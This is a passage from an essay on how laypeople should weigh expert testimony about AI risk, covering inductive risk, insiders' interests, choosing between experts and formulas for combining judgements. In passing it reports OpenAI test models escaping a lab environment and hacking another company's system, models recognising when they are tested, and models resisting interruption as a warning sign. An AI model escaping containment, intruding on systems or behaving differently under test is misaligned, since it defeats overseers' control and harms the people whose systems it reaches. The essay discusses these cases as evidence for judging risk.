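An expert who knew the evidence perfectly would still have to judge when to act on it. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we should want much stronger evidence that a toxic ingredient in a drug is below a lethal dose than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

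The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is safe, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and *D* the loss from delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and delaying it has an expected loss of *p* × *D*. Releasing it is therefore better only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*L* + *D*). If a dangerous release would be nine times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should be more than 90% sure that the model is safe before releasing it. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%.

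Two evaluators can agree that a model is 95% likely to be safe and still disagree about releasing it. Technical knowledge helps them estimate that probability and predict what would happen if the model were unsafe. It does not settle how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against the certainty of delaying a useful product. Quinnipiac measured a preference about that trade-off when it found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Researchers have no special authority to call that preference mistaken, though the result doesn't show how strict people want the standards to be.

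The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. This is good advice where it works. A company that told a regulator its system was 95% likely to be safe would be more helpful than one that only said "safe". But Rudner had already pointed out that to report 95%, a scientist must first decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

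Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such decisions come up throughout research. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. Someone who counts every borderline slide as a tumour is more likely to overstate the danger, and someone who counts none is more likely to miss it. AI evaluators face similar choices when a model gives a false answer that could be deception or a mistake.

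Douglas thought that concern about the consequences can help decide how much evidence to demand but can't count as evidence, so it doesn't let people believe whatever suits them. An evaluator who dreads missing a deceptive model may reasonably flag more borderline answers, but may not call clearly honest answers deceptive.

The public can't vote on every ambiguous answer in a test, but evaluators could publish two totals, one that includes the borderline cases and one that leaves them out. If the model passes either way, the evaluators' attitude to risk made no difference. If it passes only without those cases, whoever is responsible for the release can see that the decision depends on more than technical skill.

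## Interests, inside knowledge and choosing between experts

Experts' judgements can reflect their interests as well as their attitude to risk. Money, career and loyalty can lead them to say something other than what they have good reason to believe. Outsiders can usually find out what an expert stands to gain more easily than what the expert knows, so they are tempted to judge what the expert says by motive alone.

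### Interests that push both ways

Staff at AI companies have reasons to play down the technology's danger. Reassurance pleases customers and gives governments less reason to interfere, and employees who own shares lose money if a regulator blocks their employer's best product.

Alarm can also benefit AI companies, because a warning that a model is dangerous implies that it is powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see the companies' talk of threats to humanity as an attempt to make their products seem all-powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's 10% estimate for either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But alarm also creates political problems for the companies. Senator Moreno used Hubinger's figure to attack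 that offering, and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that AI leaders were becoming a political liability.

When an expert has a stake in AI, it helps more to ask what they would gain from a particular claim, and what they lost by making it, than to ask only whether they have an interest. Knowing that someone owns shares doesn't show in which direction to correct their testimony. A reader who dismisses a company's reassurances because it wants sales, and its warnings because it wants publicity, will learn nothing from it.

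People outside the companies have interests too. Safety researchers find it easier to raise money when donors believe in the danger. Someone who has spent ten years on an alternative to language models has reason to hope that language models will stall. Caution can be the safer choice in universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a doctoral student who said that academics who raise the idea of runaway AI progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". None of these people need be lying, since most of us look harder for flaws in conclusions we dislike.

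Prior belief also influences who enters a field. Suppose a fifth of new machine-learning graduates think AI will soon transform the world, and they are four times as likely as the others to join a frontier company. Half of the company's recruits will then hold that belief before they have seen anything secret. Their agreement would look like the effect of inside knowledge even if the company had no secrets.

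### What the 1,171 employees had seen

In July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They wanted to make it possible to slow down later, but Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

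Many signatories could use models before release and see internal test results, and they knew how much of their own research AI was already doing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company's internal system. The public read a description of the incident, while some OpenAI staff could presumably study the records of what the models did.

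The signatories' inside knowledge bears on some parts of their statement much more than others.

| Claim or request | How much inside knowledge helps |
|---|---|
| Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | A great deal, since staff see unreleased systems and internal plans |
| Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI | Partly; staff know how well today's controls work, but nobody has seen such an acceleration |
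| Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone | A great deal for their own company, very little for countries |
| The world lacks the tools to pace progress | Considerably for technical tools, less for treaties and regulation |
| The US government should support an effort to develop them | Very little, since this is a political choice |

The comments that some signatories added vary in the same way. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. His comment draws on test results he has seen, though it also suggests that evaluators can't predict them well. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Other researchers can run tests of this kind, so outsiders needn't rely on Song's word. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI to a runaway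 nuclear chain reaction, an analogy that anyone could make.

Outsiders should therefore give the most weight to the opening claim, that the companies believed they were close to automating AI research. Later events fit that claim. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern".

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because colleagues looking at the same internal results can all misread them. Signing was also fairly safe. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so most signatories at those two companies were agreeing with their employer.

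### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he means rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He was responding to a plan that Amodei published in November, rather than to the July statement. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the plan, which includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

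Sacks argues that such rules impose fixed costs. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company may benefit overall even though the rules restrict it, because they hurt its rivals more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower pace, and the company in front has the least to lose if everyone slows down together.

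The reply is that Amodei and many other signatories were asking for limits on their own work. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply to the companies with the strongest models, and a size threshold could exempt the small custom models that Sacks worries about. His charge fits the July statement even less well, since it proposed only research into ways of slowing down, with no audits or licences.

In September, Sacks told the companies that they could simply slow down themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But a company that sincerely feared the race would have good reason to want binding rules, because its competitors would carry on if it stopped alone. A cynical market leader would want such rules too, so asking for them is weak evidence of whether a company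 is sincere or cynical.

Actions that companies take against their own interests are better evidence than what they say. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which is hard to explain as marketing. But Axios quotes the New York politician Alex Bores, who pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A company deserves less credit for calling for restraint in general if it opposes specific measures.

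If Sacks were right about the motive, Amodei's testimony would deserve less weight, but the audits could still work. People can assess the audits without trusting anyone at Anthropic, by asking what an auditor would have caught in the summer's escapes.

### How freely insiders can speak

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a useful case because he gave up money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. (He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.)

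The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but he could still be mistaken. His public post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he feared it would have to cut corners in future. So his accusation against Anthropic rested on a prediction about how companies behave under pressure, which outsiders can make too. His remark that models know when someone is testing them, and think about it, came directly from his work and deserves more deference.

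Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried. Hubinger responded publicly, agreeing with Coxon about the danger but saying he believed Anthropic was trying its best. A senior researcher at Anthropic could therefore keep his job, at least for a while, after saying that the company's work might kill everyone.

In the other case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. OpenAI said they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the summer's hacking incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes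 OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and the researchers say in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI didn't describe the breach in detail and the researchers have reputations to defend. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as security flaws that attackers could exploit. But the researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could be true even if the firings were justified, because colleagues may not know exactly what they are allowed to say and may therefore say much less.

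If so, the public should be careful about what it infers from silence. Silence is a good sign if staff who see a serious problem speak out nine times in ten. But if they speak out only one time in ten, silence is almost as likely when there is a problem as when there isn't, so it provides hardly any reassurance.

### Company and academic researchers on self-improving AI

Field and colleagues' interviews give a better view of what insiders think when their names are hidden. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The main subject was an *intelligence explosion*, in which each AI builds a better one, faster each time, until the process needs no people.

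Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student thought that language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

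The interviewees explained this divide in several ways. A former company researcher said that insiders had watched progress from year to year and seen earlier objections prove false. Others pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics' careers depend instead on reviewers who reward criticism.

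The former employees could help separate these explanations, since they no longer receive a salary from the company but keep much of their inside knowledge. Their views were mixed, but four people are too few to support any conclusion. Events are more informative. If OpenAI's account of its research intern is accurate, AI has moved in the direction that company researchers expected a year earlier. This is some evidence that their inside knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show that an explosion will follow.

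The divide may be smaller than it looks. The far larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found that industry staff and other experts usually made similar forecasts. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. An AI system, Claude, sorted the answers into categories for comparisons between groups. The interviews are weak evidence of how many researchers hold each view, though they are good evidence of the reasons researchers give.

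They also suggest that outsiders will find it harder to check what insiders say. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve for internal use any AI that can do AI research, and a fifth expected public release. (The abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25, perhaps because it counts some people with mixed views.) If the half who expected internal use are right, the public will depend more on the testimony of people whose employers control what they can say.

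### Certainty a step away from the makers

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people most certain of a technology are often those one step removed from making it. The engineers knew how much could go wrong with a guidance system. Officials who were committed to the missiles but hadn't done the measurements trusted the accuracy figures. Critics and people who backed rival weapons also had doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers dips in the middle.

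University College London's survey of AI researchers seems to support him. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* quotes its conclusion that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. About half of them (51%) thought that AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, and 24% disagreed. But that split shows disagreement among the researchers, each of whom may be quite sure of their own answer. The British public was also gloomier about AI than the researchers were, so enchantment doesn't simply grow with distance. MacKenzie's trough, which has doubters at both ends, fits that finding better.

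METR's trial of AI coding tools fits the pattern too. The developers who would do the work expected smaller time savings than the experts who only read a description of the trial. However, these forecasts measure optimism, and people can be optimistic without being certain.

The interviews are evidence against MacKenzie, because researchers at frontier companies are as close to the technology as anyone and were the most likely to see a clear path ahead. He could still be partly right if developers are confident about what they can build but unsure whether they can control it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But he is only one person, and the distinction between building and controlling is easy to draw after seeing the interview results.

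MacKenzie's idea is plausible for AI, but nobody has properly tested it. Researchers could test this by asking model builders, investors, heavy users and outsiders for a range that they are 80% sure contains next year's result on some benchmark. If MacKenzie is right, investors and heavy users will give the narrowest ranges, and more than 20% of those ranges will miss the result.

### Goldman's problem of the layperson and two experts

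A layperson who has allowed for the experts' interests may still face two experts who disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how someone who can't judge the subject could reasonably choose between them. He identified five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

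François Chollet and Paul Christiano are a good test case for choosing between experts. Field and colleagues cite Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, as a critic who thinks that constraints or diminishing returns will prevent AI from rapidly escaping human understanding and control. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. According to Axios, he fears a rapid cycle of AI self-improvement. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks that most people could then die.

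**Arguments.** Christiano and Chollet disagree less than they seem to. Christiano's claim about losing control is conditional, and Chollet could accept it while denying that self-improvement will produce superintelligence quickly. The remaining question is whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the effort each improvement requires. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes three times as much research effort as the last. If AI that is twice as able supplies only twice the effort, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, say 12 months, then 18, then 27. If it supplies four times the effort, the doublings take 12 months, then nine, then just under seven.

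Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that science has kept a roughly steady pace although the number of scientists has grown enormously. This is evidence of steep diminishing returns. Christiano's side can answer that a company can copy an AI researcher far faster than a university can train a human one. The reply is that copies need chips, and 11 of Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit. A layperson can follow this exchange and see that neither side has ignored the other's main point. Goldman warned that the quicker or smoother debater isn't necessarily right, so reading such arguments is safer than watching them.

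**Agreement.** Most of the 25 interviewees took self-improvement seriously, which favours Christiano, but most interviews also contained doubts about explosive growth, which favours Chollet. Goldman argued that counting the people on each side can mislead, because a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's testimony. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument doesn't always hold. Followers who chose their guru carefully, for instance, add some evidence that the guru is worth following. Nobody knows how carefully AI researchers choose whom to follow, so the numbers are little help here.

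OpenAI appointed Christiano to its board's safety committee. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles that leading companies have used to show off their models' reasoning. People who know the field evidently respect both men, so their credentials don't show whose judgement to trust more.

**Interests.** Christiano has built his career on the dangers of AI, and now helps govern a company that sells it. Chollet co-founded a company looking for a different route to general intelligence, so he benefits if people think current methods will run into limits. These interests roughly cancel out.

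Neither Christiano nor Chollet has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, because there has never been one. On nearer-term questions, there is little evidence, and it doesn't favour either man. In 2022 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, close to the median expert forecast in the tournament. Language models did poorly on Chollet's puzzles for about five years, as he had expected, until an OpenAI model scored above 75% in late 2024.

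In this dispute, only the arguments still help a layperson choose, and they don't help much. Track records could eventually decide it if both men forecast something measurable, such as how much a given increase in computing power will speed up AI research next year. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that laypeople who try to settle such cases won't reliably reach a better-justified judgement. That seems right if settling a case means picking a winner. But a layperson who learns that the answer depends on research effort and chips, and ends up unsure, is in a better position than one who chose the more famous expert.

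### Judging outside one's field

Both experts might also be judging matters outside their fields of expertise. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls people who do this "epistemic trespassers". He thinks they are everywhere, and that recognising this should make us more modest.

Trespassing is hard to avoid on questions that belong to several fields at once, which Ballantyne calls "hybridized". *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable power, which requires engineering, climatology and other subjects. An engineer is better qualified to answer than a complete layperson, but is still trespassing on part of the question, and may not notice because the part they understand feels like the whole question.

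The chance that AI will kill everyone is a question of this kind. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped to create modern AI, has put it at 10% to 20%. Like Hubinger, he is an expert on only some of the steps this estimate depends on. Sceptics also make claims that go beyond their expertise. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". To know that, he would need to understand both the systems and the people who fear them.

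If experts could never judge matters outside their own field, nobody could answer questions that span several fields, since no one is an expert in all of them. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that judging outside one's field is justified more often than most philosophers think, provided that the person has relevant skills and evidence and knows when and to whom to defer. An AI researcher could meet that condition by estimating how likely dangerous systems are and asking biologists and security specialists what such systems could do to people. If a researcher gives only a final percentage, a layperson can ask which parts of the estimate came from someone who knew the subject.

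## How to set the weight: tests of expertise and the arithmetic of combining judgements

A layperson who knows which parts of an estimate came from a specialist still has to decide how much weight to give them. Psychologists have ways to test whether someone's judgement is skilled, and statisticians have formulas for combining one person's judgement with another's.

### What an expert would have to show

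After his survey of the professions, Shanteau worked with David Weiss on a test for fields where nobody knows the right answers. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, they argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases and consistently to similar ones. Their index divides discrimination by inconsistency, so a higher ratio is better.

Suppose two evaluators read three transcripts of conversations with an AI system and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the system was deceiving the user. A month later they rate the same transcripts again without seeing their earlier ratings.

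| | Transcript 1 | Transcript 2 | Transcript 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 10, 14 | 48, 52 | 86, 90 | 2,888 | 8 | 361 |
| Evaluator B | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

Inconsistency is the average variance between two ratings of the same transcript. Discrimination is the variance of the three transcripts' average ratings, doubled because each average comes from two ratings. Random ratings would typically give a ratio near 1, so B's ratings are no evidence of skill.

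A high ratio doesn't prove skill either. Evaluator A could have got 361 by rating longer conversations as more deceptive, and a consistent astrologer would also get a high ratio. But people with higher ratios tend to be more accurate. When 12 experienced golfers putted at a target, a ratio calculated only from how far the ball travelled ranked them in a similar order to their accuracy (rank correlation 0.68).

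Calibration needs a separate test, because people who know more aren't necessarily better at judging how much they know. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information technology professionals and undergraduates estimated quantities such as the number of Americans who banked online, giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. The professionals' estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the answer less than half the time.

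Small probabilities are especially hard to check. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and is exactly right about all of them, there is still a 37% chance that none will happen. If none did, an observer would have little reason to prefer that person to someone who had said 0.1% each time.

An expert who deserves more weight than laypeople should also beat both them and any simple rule they could use instead on the same questions. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did better than the public but not than trend extrapolation.

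One impressive success isn't enough to show expertise. Larrick and Feiler cite research finding that economists whose extreme predictions came true did much worse on later ones. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 may have understood the technology, or may predict rapid progress in everything. Researchers could find out by splitting forecasters' questions into two batches and checking whether those who did well on one also did well on the other. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) uses the term "random expert hypothesis" for the assumption that they wouldn't, because differences in experts' performance are due to chance. Anyone who combines experts' answers without looking at their records is relying on this assumption.

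Rewording a question shouldn't change an expert's answer much. How much change is acceptable depends on the size of the disagreement being judged. In the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. If asking for odds instead of a percentage also changed the experts' median by a factor of eight, the gap between the groups would be no larger than the effect of the answer format.

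Finally, skill has to carry over to the question at issue. The tests would therefore differ between kinds of question.

| Question | What would earn an expert extra weight | Can anyone test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| What can a new model do? | Predicting which unseen tasks it will complete, better than people who use such models every day | Yes, within days |
| What will AI be able to do in five years? | Beating laypeople, skilled forecasters and trends on several batches of five-year questions | Partly, with shorter deadlines |
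| How likely is a catastrophe? | Forecasting warning signs well, giving stable and consistent estimates, and showing that skill with warning signs carries over to disasters | Everything except the carry-over |

No forecasting test can show how much risk is acceptable, since that depends partly on values.

### Testing judgements of danger now

Researchers can ask people to forecast whether particular warning signs will appear within a year or two. For example, they could ask whether an independent evaluator will report by the end of 2027 that a model copied itself to an outside computer without permission, or how many of the next ten leading models will resist an interruption in a published test. They should compare forecasts from experts, laypeople and a simple rule, such as "the same as last year", on the same list of questions. The list should be long and include reassuring signs, because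 otherwise anyone who always expects trouble could do well in a bad year.

Experts should also say in advance how each warning sign would change their estimate of the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the chance of a particular warning sign at 30%, and says they would raise their estimate to 20% if the sign appeared. To be consistent, they must lower it to about 5.7% if the sign doesn't appear, because 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% is about 10%. If they say it would stay at 10%, they have contradicted themselves, and researchers can detect this without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. When the deadline arrives, researchers can also check whether people change their estimates as they said they would.

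An expert who forecast warning signs well would deserve a lot of weight on later warning signs but much less on extinction. In the adversarial collaboration between worried experts and sceptics, answering even one of the best questions about events before 2030 was expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link in its tournament between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, though it can look again in 2030, when more of the questions will have answers.

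Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Two groups forecast something that nobody can check, such as the chance of extinction by 2100, and each person earns more the closer they come to the other group's median. If the other group is thinking carefully, the best way to predict its median may be to think carefully about the question.

This encourages effort, but it can't expose a mistake that both groups make. It also penalises people for using evidence that others lack. A researcher who has seen alarming secret test results might put the risk at 15%, know that everyone else will say 3%, and win the prize by saying 3%. Understanding opponents' views also doesn't make someone right. The worried experts and sceptics mostly understood each other's views and still disagreed.

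### The best weighted average of two estimates

Suppose an expert and a layperson, whose accuracy has been tested, both estimate what share of a company's paperwork an AI system could complete without mistakes. Assume that both are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *s* and *t* be the standard deviations of the expert's and the layperson's errors, which measure the errors' typical size. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if knowing one person's error wouldn't help you guess the other's.

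If the expert gets a share *w* of the weight and the layperson gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined estimate's error is

*w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*t*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rst*.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, plot this as a U-shaped curve. The best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

2*ws*² − 2(1 − *w*)*t*² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*rst* = 0.

Solving for *w* gives the expert's share:

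*w* = (*t*² − *rst*) ÷ (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*).

Say the expert's errors are typically 10 percentage points and the layperson's 20, and that the expert's estimate is 60% and the layperson's 40%.

| Correlation between errors | Expert's share | Combined estimate | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 56% | 8.9 points |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 9.7 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 10 points |
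| 0.8 | 133% | 67% | 8.9 points |

When the errors are independent, the layperson's estimate is worth a fifth of the weight even though it is much less accurate, because the two people's mistakes partly cancel out. A plain average would have a typical error of 11.2 points, which is worse than using the expert's estimate alone.

The layperson's share falls to zero when *r* reaches *s* ÷ *t*, which is 0.5 here. This could happen if the layperson read the expert's estimate in a newspaper and misremembered it. The layperson's error would then be the expert's error plus unrelated noise, and the correlation between the two errors would be exactly *s* ÷ *t*. It makes sense to ignore the layperson's garbled copy when the expert's own estimate is available. Friedman's alarm about Mythos may have been partly such a copy, if he was relying on Anthropic's account.

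Above that point, the formula gives the layperson a negative share, so the best estimate lies beyond the expert's, on the side away from the layperson's. If both people tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the layperson by more, a layperson's estimate that is far too low suggests that the expert's is somewhat low too. *Too similar to combine*, a paper on negative weights, notes that forecasters usually set them to zero, which is safe but not optimal. This is often sensible in practice. If someone gives the expert a 133% share because they think the correlation is 0.8, but it is really 0.5, the typical error rises to 11.5 points, compared with 10 for the expert alone. Ordinary lay judgement therefore adds nothing useful once the correlation reaches *s* ÷ *t*, unless someone knows the correlation well enough to risk giving the layperson a negative share.

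A weighted average can't remove a bias that the expert and the layperson share. If both guess 15 points too low on average, every weighted average of their guesses will be too low by the same amount. AI forecasts seem to have this problem. By 2026 AI had overtaken both the experts' and the public's median forecasts for FrontierMath in 2030, so any weighted average of the two would have been too low. Correcting a shared bias requires other information, such as a trend or a record of how far earlier forecasts missed.

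### How much ten warnings are worth

Experts often give people a warning rather than a numerical estimate. A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a warning. It is the chance that the expert would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real. If an expert would give warnings for 60% of deceptive AI models and 30% of honest ones, those warnings have a likelihood ratio of 2.

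The calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% chance that a new model deceives its testers, or odds of 1 to 9. One expert's warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. Ten such warnings, if independent, double the original odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, or over 99%.

Ten AI researchers rarely make independent judgements, since they read the same papers and may have run the same tests. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) gives a formula for combining the probabilities given by experts who are equally good and equally correlated. It assumes that each expert's evidence amounts to a single number, or signal. The signals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with one average if the claim is true, another if it is false, and the same spread in both cases. Among true claims, and likewise among false ones, the correlation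 between any two experts' signals is ρ.

Under these assumptions, *n* experts count as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten experts count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. If each expert's signal would double the odds on its own, all ten together multiply them by 2 to the power of 1.8, which is about 3.5. The chance that the model is deceptive rises from 10% to 28%, not 99%.

Adding more experts barely helps. As their number grows, the value of their combined judgement approaches that of 1 ÷ ρ independent experts, which here is two. If all 1,171 signatories of the July statement gave such a warning, the chance would be only 31%. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls such upper limits "remarkably low".

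The correlation alone doesn't determine how much weight a set of warnings deserves, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group whose members all copy a single vote with some probability and otherwise vote independently. If that probability is 0.5, the correlation between any two votes is 0.5, as before. If each expert warns about 60% of deceptive models and 30% of honest ones, ten warnings out of ten multiply the odds of deception by only about 2, because the experts almost certainly all copied one vote. Eight warnings and two dissents multiply the odds by about 84, because the disagreement proves that the experts voted independently. That would raise a listener's probability of deception from 10% to 90%.

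Real groups aren't this simple, but an occasional dissent makes the others' agreement more convincing. A listener should also ask how a consensus arose before deciding how much weight to give it.

Hearing the experts' reasons also helps. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) treats each expert's belief as a sum of pieces of evidence, some of which other experts also have. A listener needs to hear the reasons to tell which pieces overlap and count each one only once. Ten researchers who all cite the summer's escape from OpenAI's lab provide one piece of evidence about that event, and an eleventh who has tested a different model for deception adds another. The paper proposes paying experts according to how much they improve the forecast of a supervisor who commits to ignoring any report that comes without reasons.

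When an expert gives a probability, listeners also need to know what probability the expert started from. Two experts might both say in a survey that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. One may have thought so before studying AI and found nothing that changes the odds, while the other may have started at 1% and found evidence that multiplies them by 11.

### Should an expert's view replace one's own reasons?

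Philosophers disagree about what to do with one's own opinion after hearing from an authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's instructions *replace* the reasons people would otherwise weigh for themselves. The authority has already taken those reasons into account, so weighing them again would count them twice. Raz thought this justified when people would follow their reasons better by obeying than by deciding for themselves. Linda Zagzebski applied a similar idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons if that person is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes.

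Jennifer Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers whose testimony people *add* to their other evidence. She worries that someone who has set aside all their own reasons couldn't recognise when an authority says something absurd or monstrous. For instance, a follower who defers completely to a cult leader sets aside the reasons they would need to reject the leader's claims.

Under the formulas, an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's when the expert already knows everything the layperson knows, because the layperson's judgement then gets zero weight. This is the case when an experienced researcher tells an outsider why a training run has failed.

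A layperson who has evidence that the expert lacks should add it to the expert's judgement. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its diagnostic system has a serious fault at 10%, and a nurse has seen failures on the ward that are three times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. The nurse should multiply the developer's odds of 1 to 9 by three, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. If the developer has already read the nurse's reports and allowed for them, the nurse should accept the 10%.

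Deferring completely to an expert and combining the expert's opinion with one's own often lead to the same action. Suppose a doctor is right about some yes-or-no question 90% of the time and a patient 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right 79% of the time, so a patient who combines the two opinions will still do what the doctor recommends. But the patient should be less confident than if they had agreed, because when they agree they are right about 95% of the time. That difference matters if there is time to get another opinion.

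Lackey's worry about absurd claims is also right, even where the expert usually knows best. Suppose a listener is 95% sure that a speaker is a reliable expert, and the speaker then says something that a reliable expert would say once in a thousand times and a crank would say one time in five. The chance that the speaker is reliable falls from 95% to about 9%. The listener needs some knowledge of their own to notice how strange the claim is. A defender of replacement can answer that people may use their own reasons to decide whether to trust someone, and set those reasons aside only while the trust lasts. This is a sensible compromise, and it makes the two positions much closer than they first appear.

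Replacing one's own judgement with an expert's has another problem when the question is AI catastrophe. It requires an expert who is more likely than the layperson to be right, and nobody has passed the test that would show this for the whole question. Still, a layperson who has only read the news has little evidence that researchers don't also have. They have good reason to defer to researchers on how reliably developers can control today's models, but much less reason to adopt any one researcher's probability of catastrophe.

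### When the inputs are guesses

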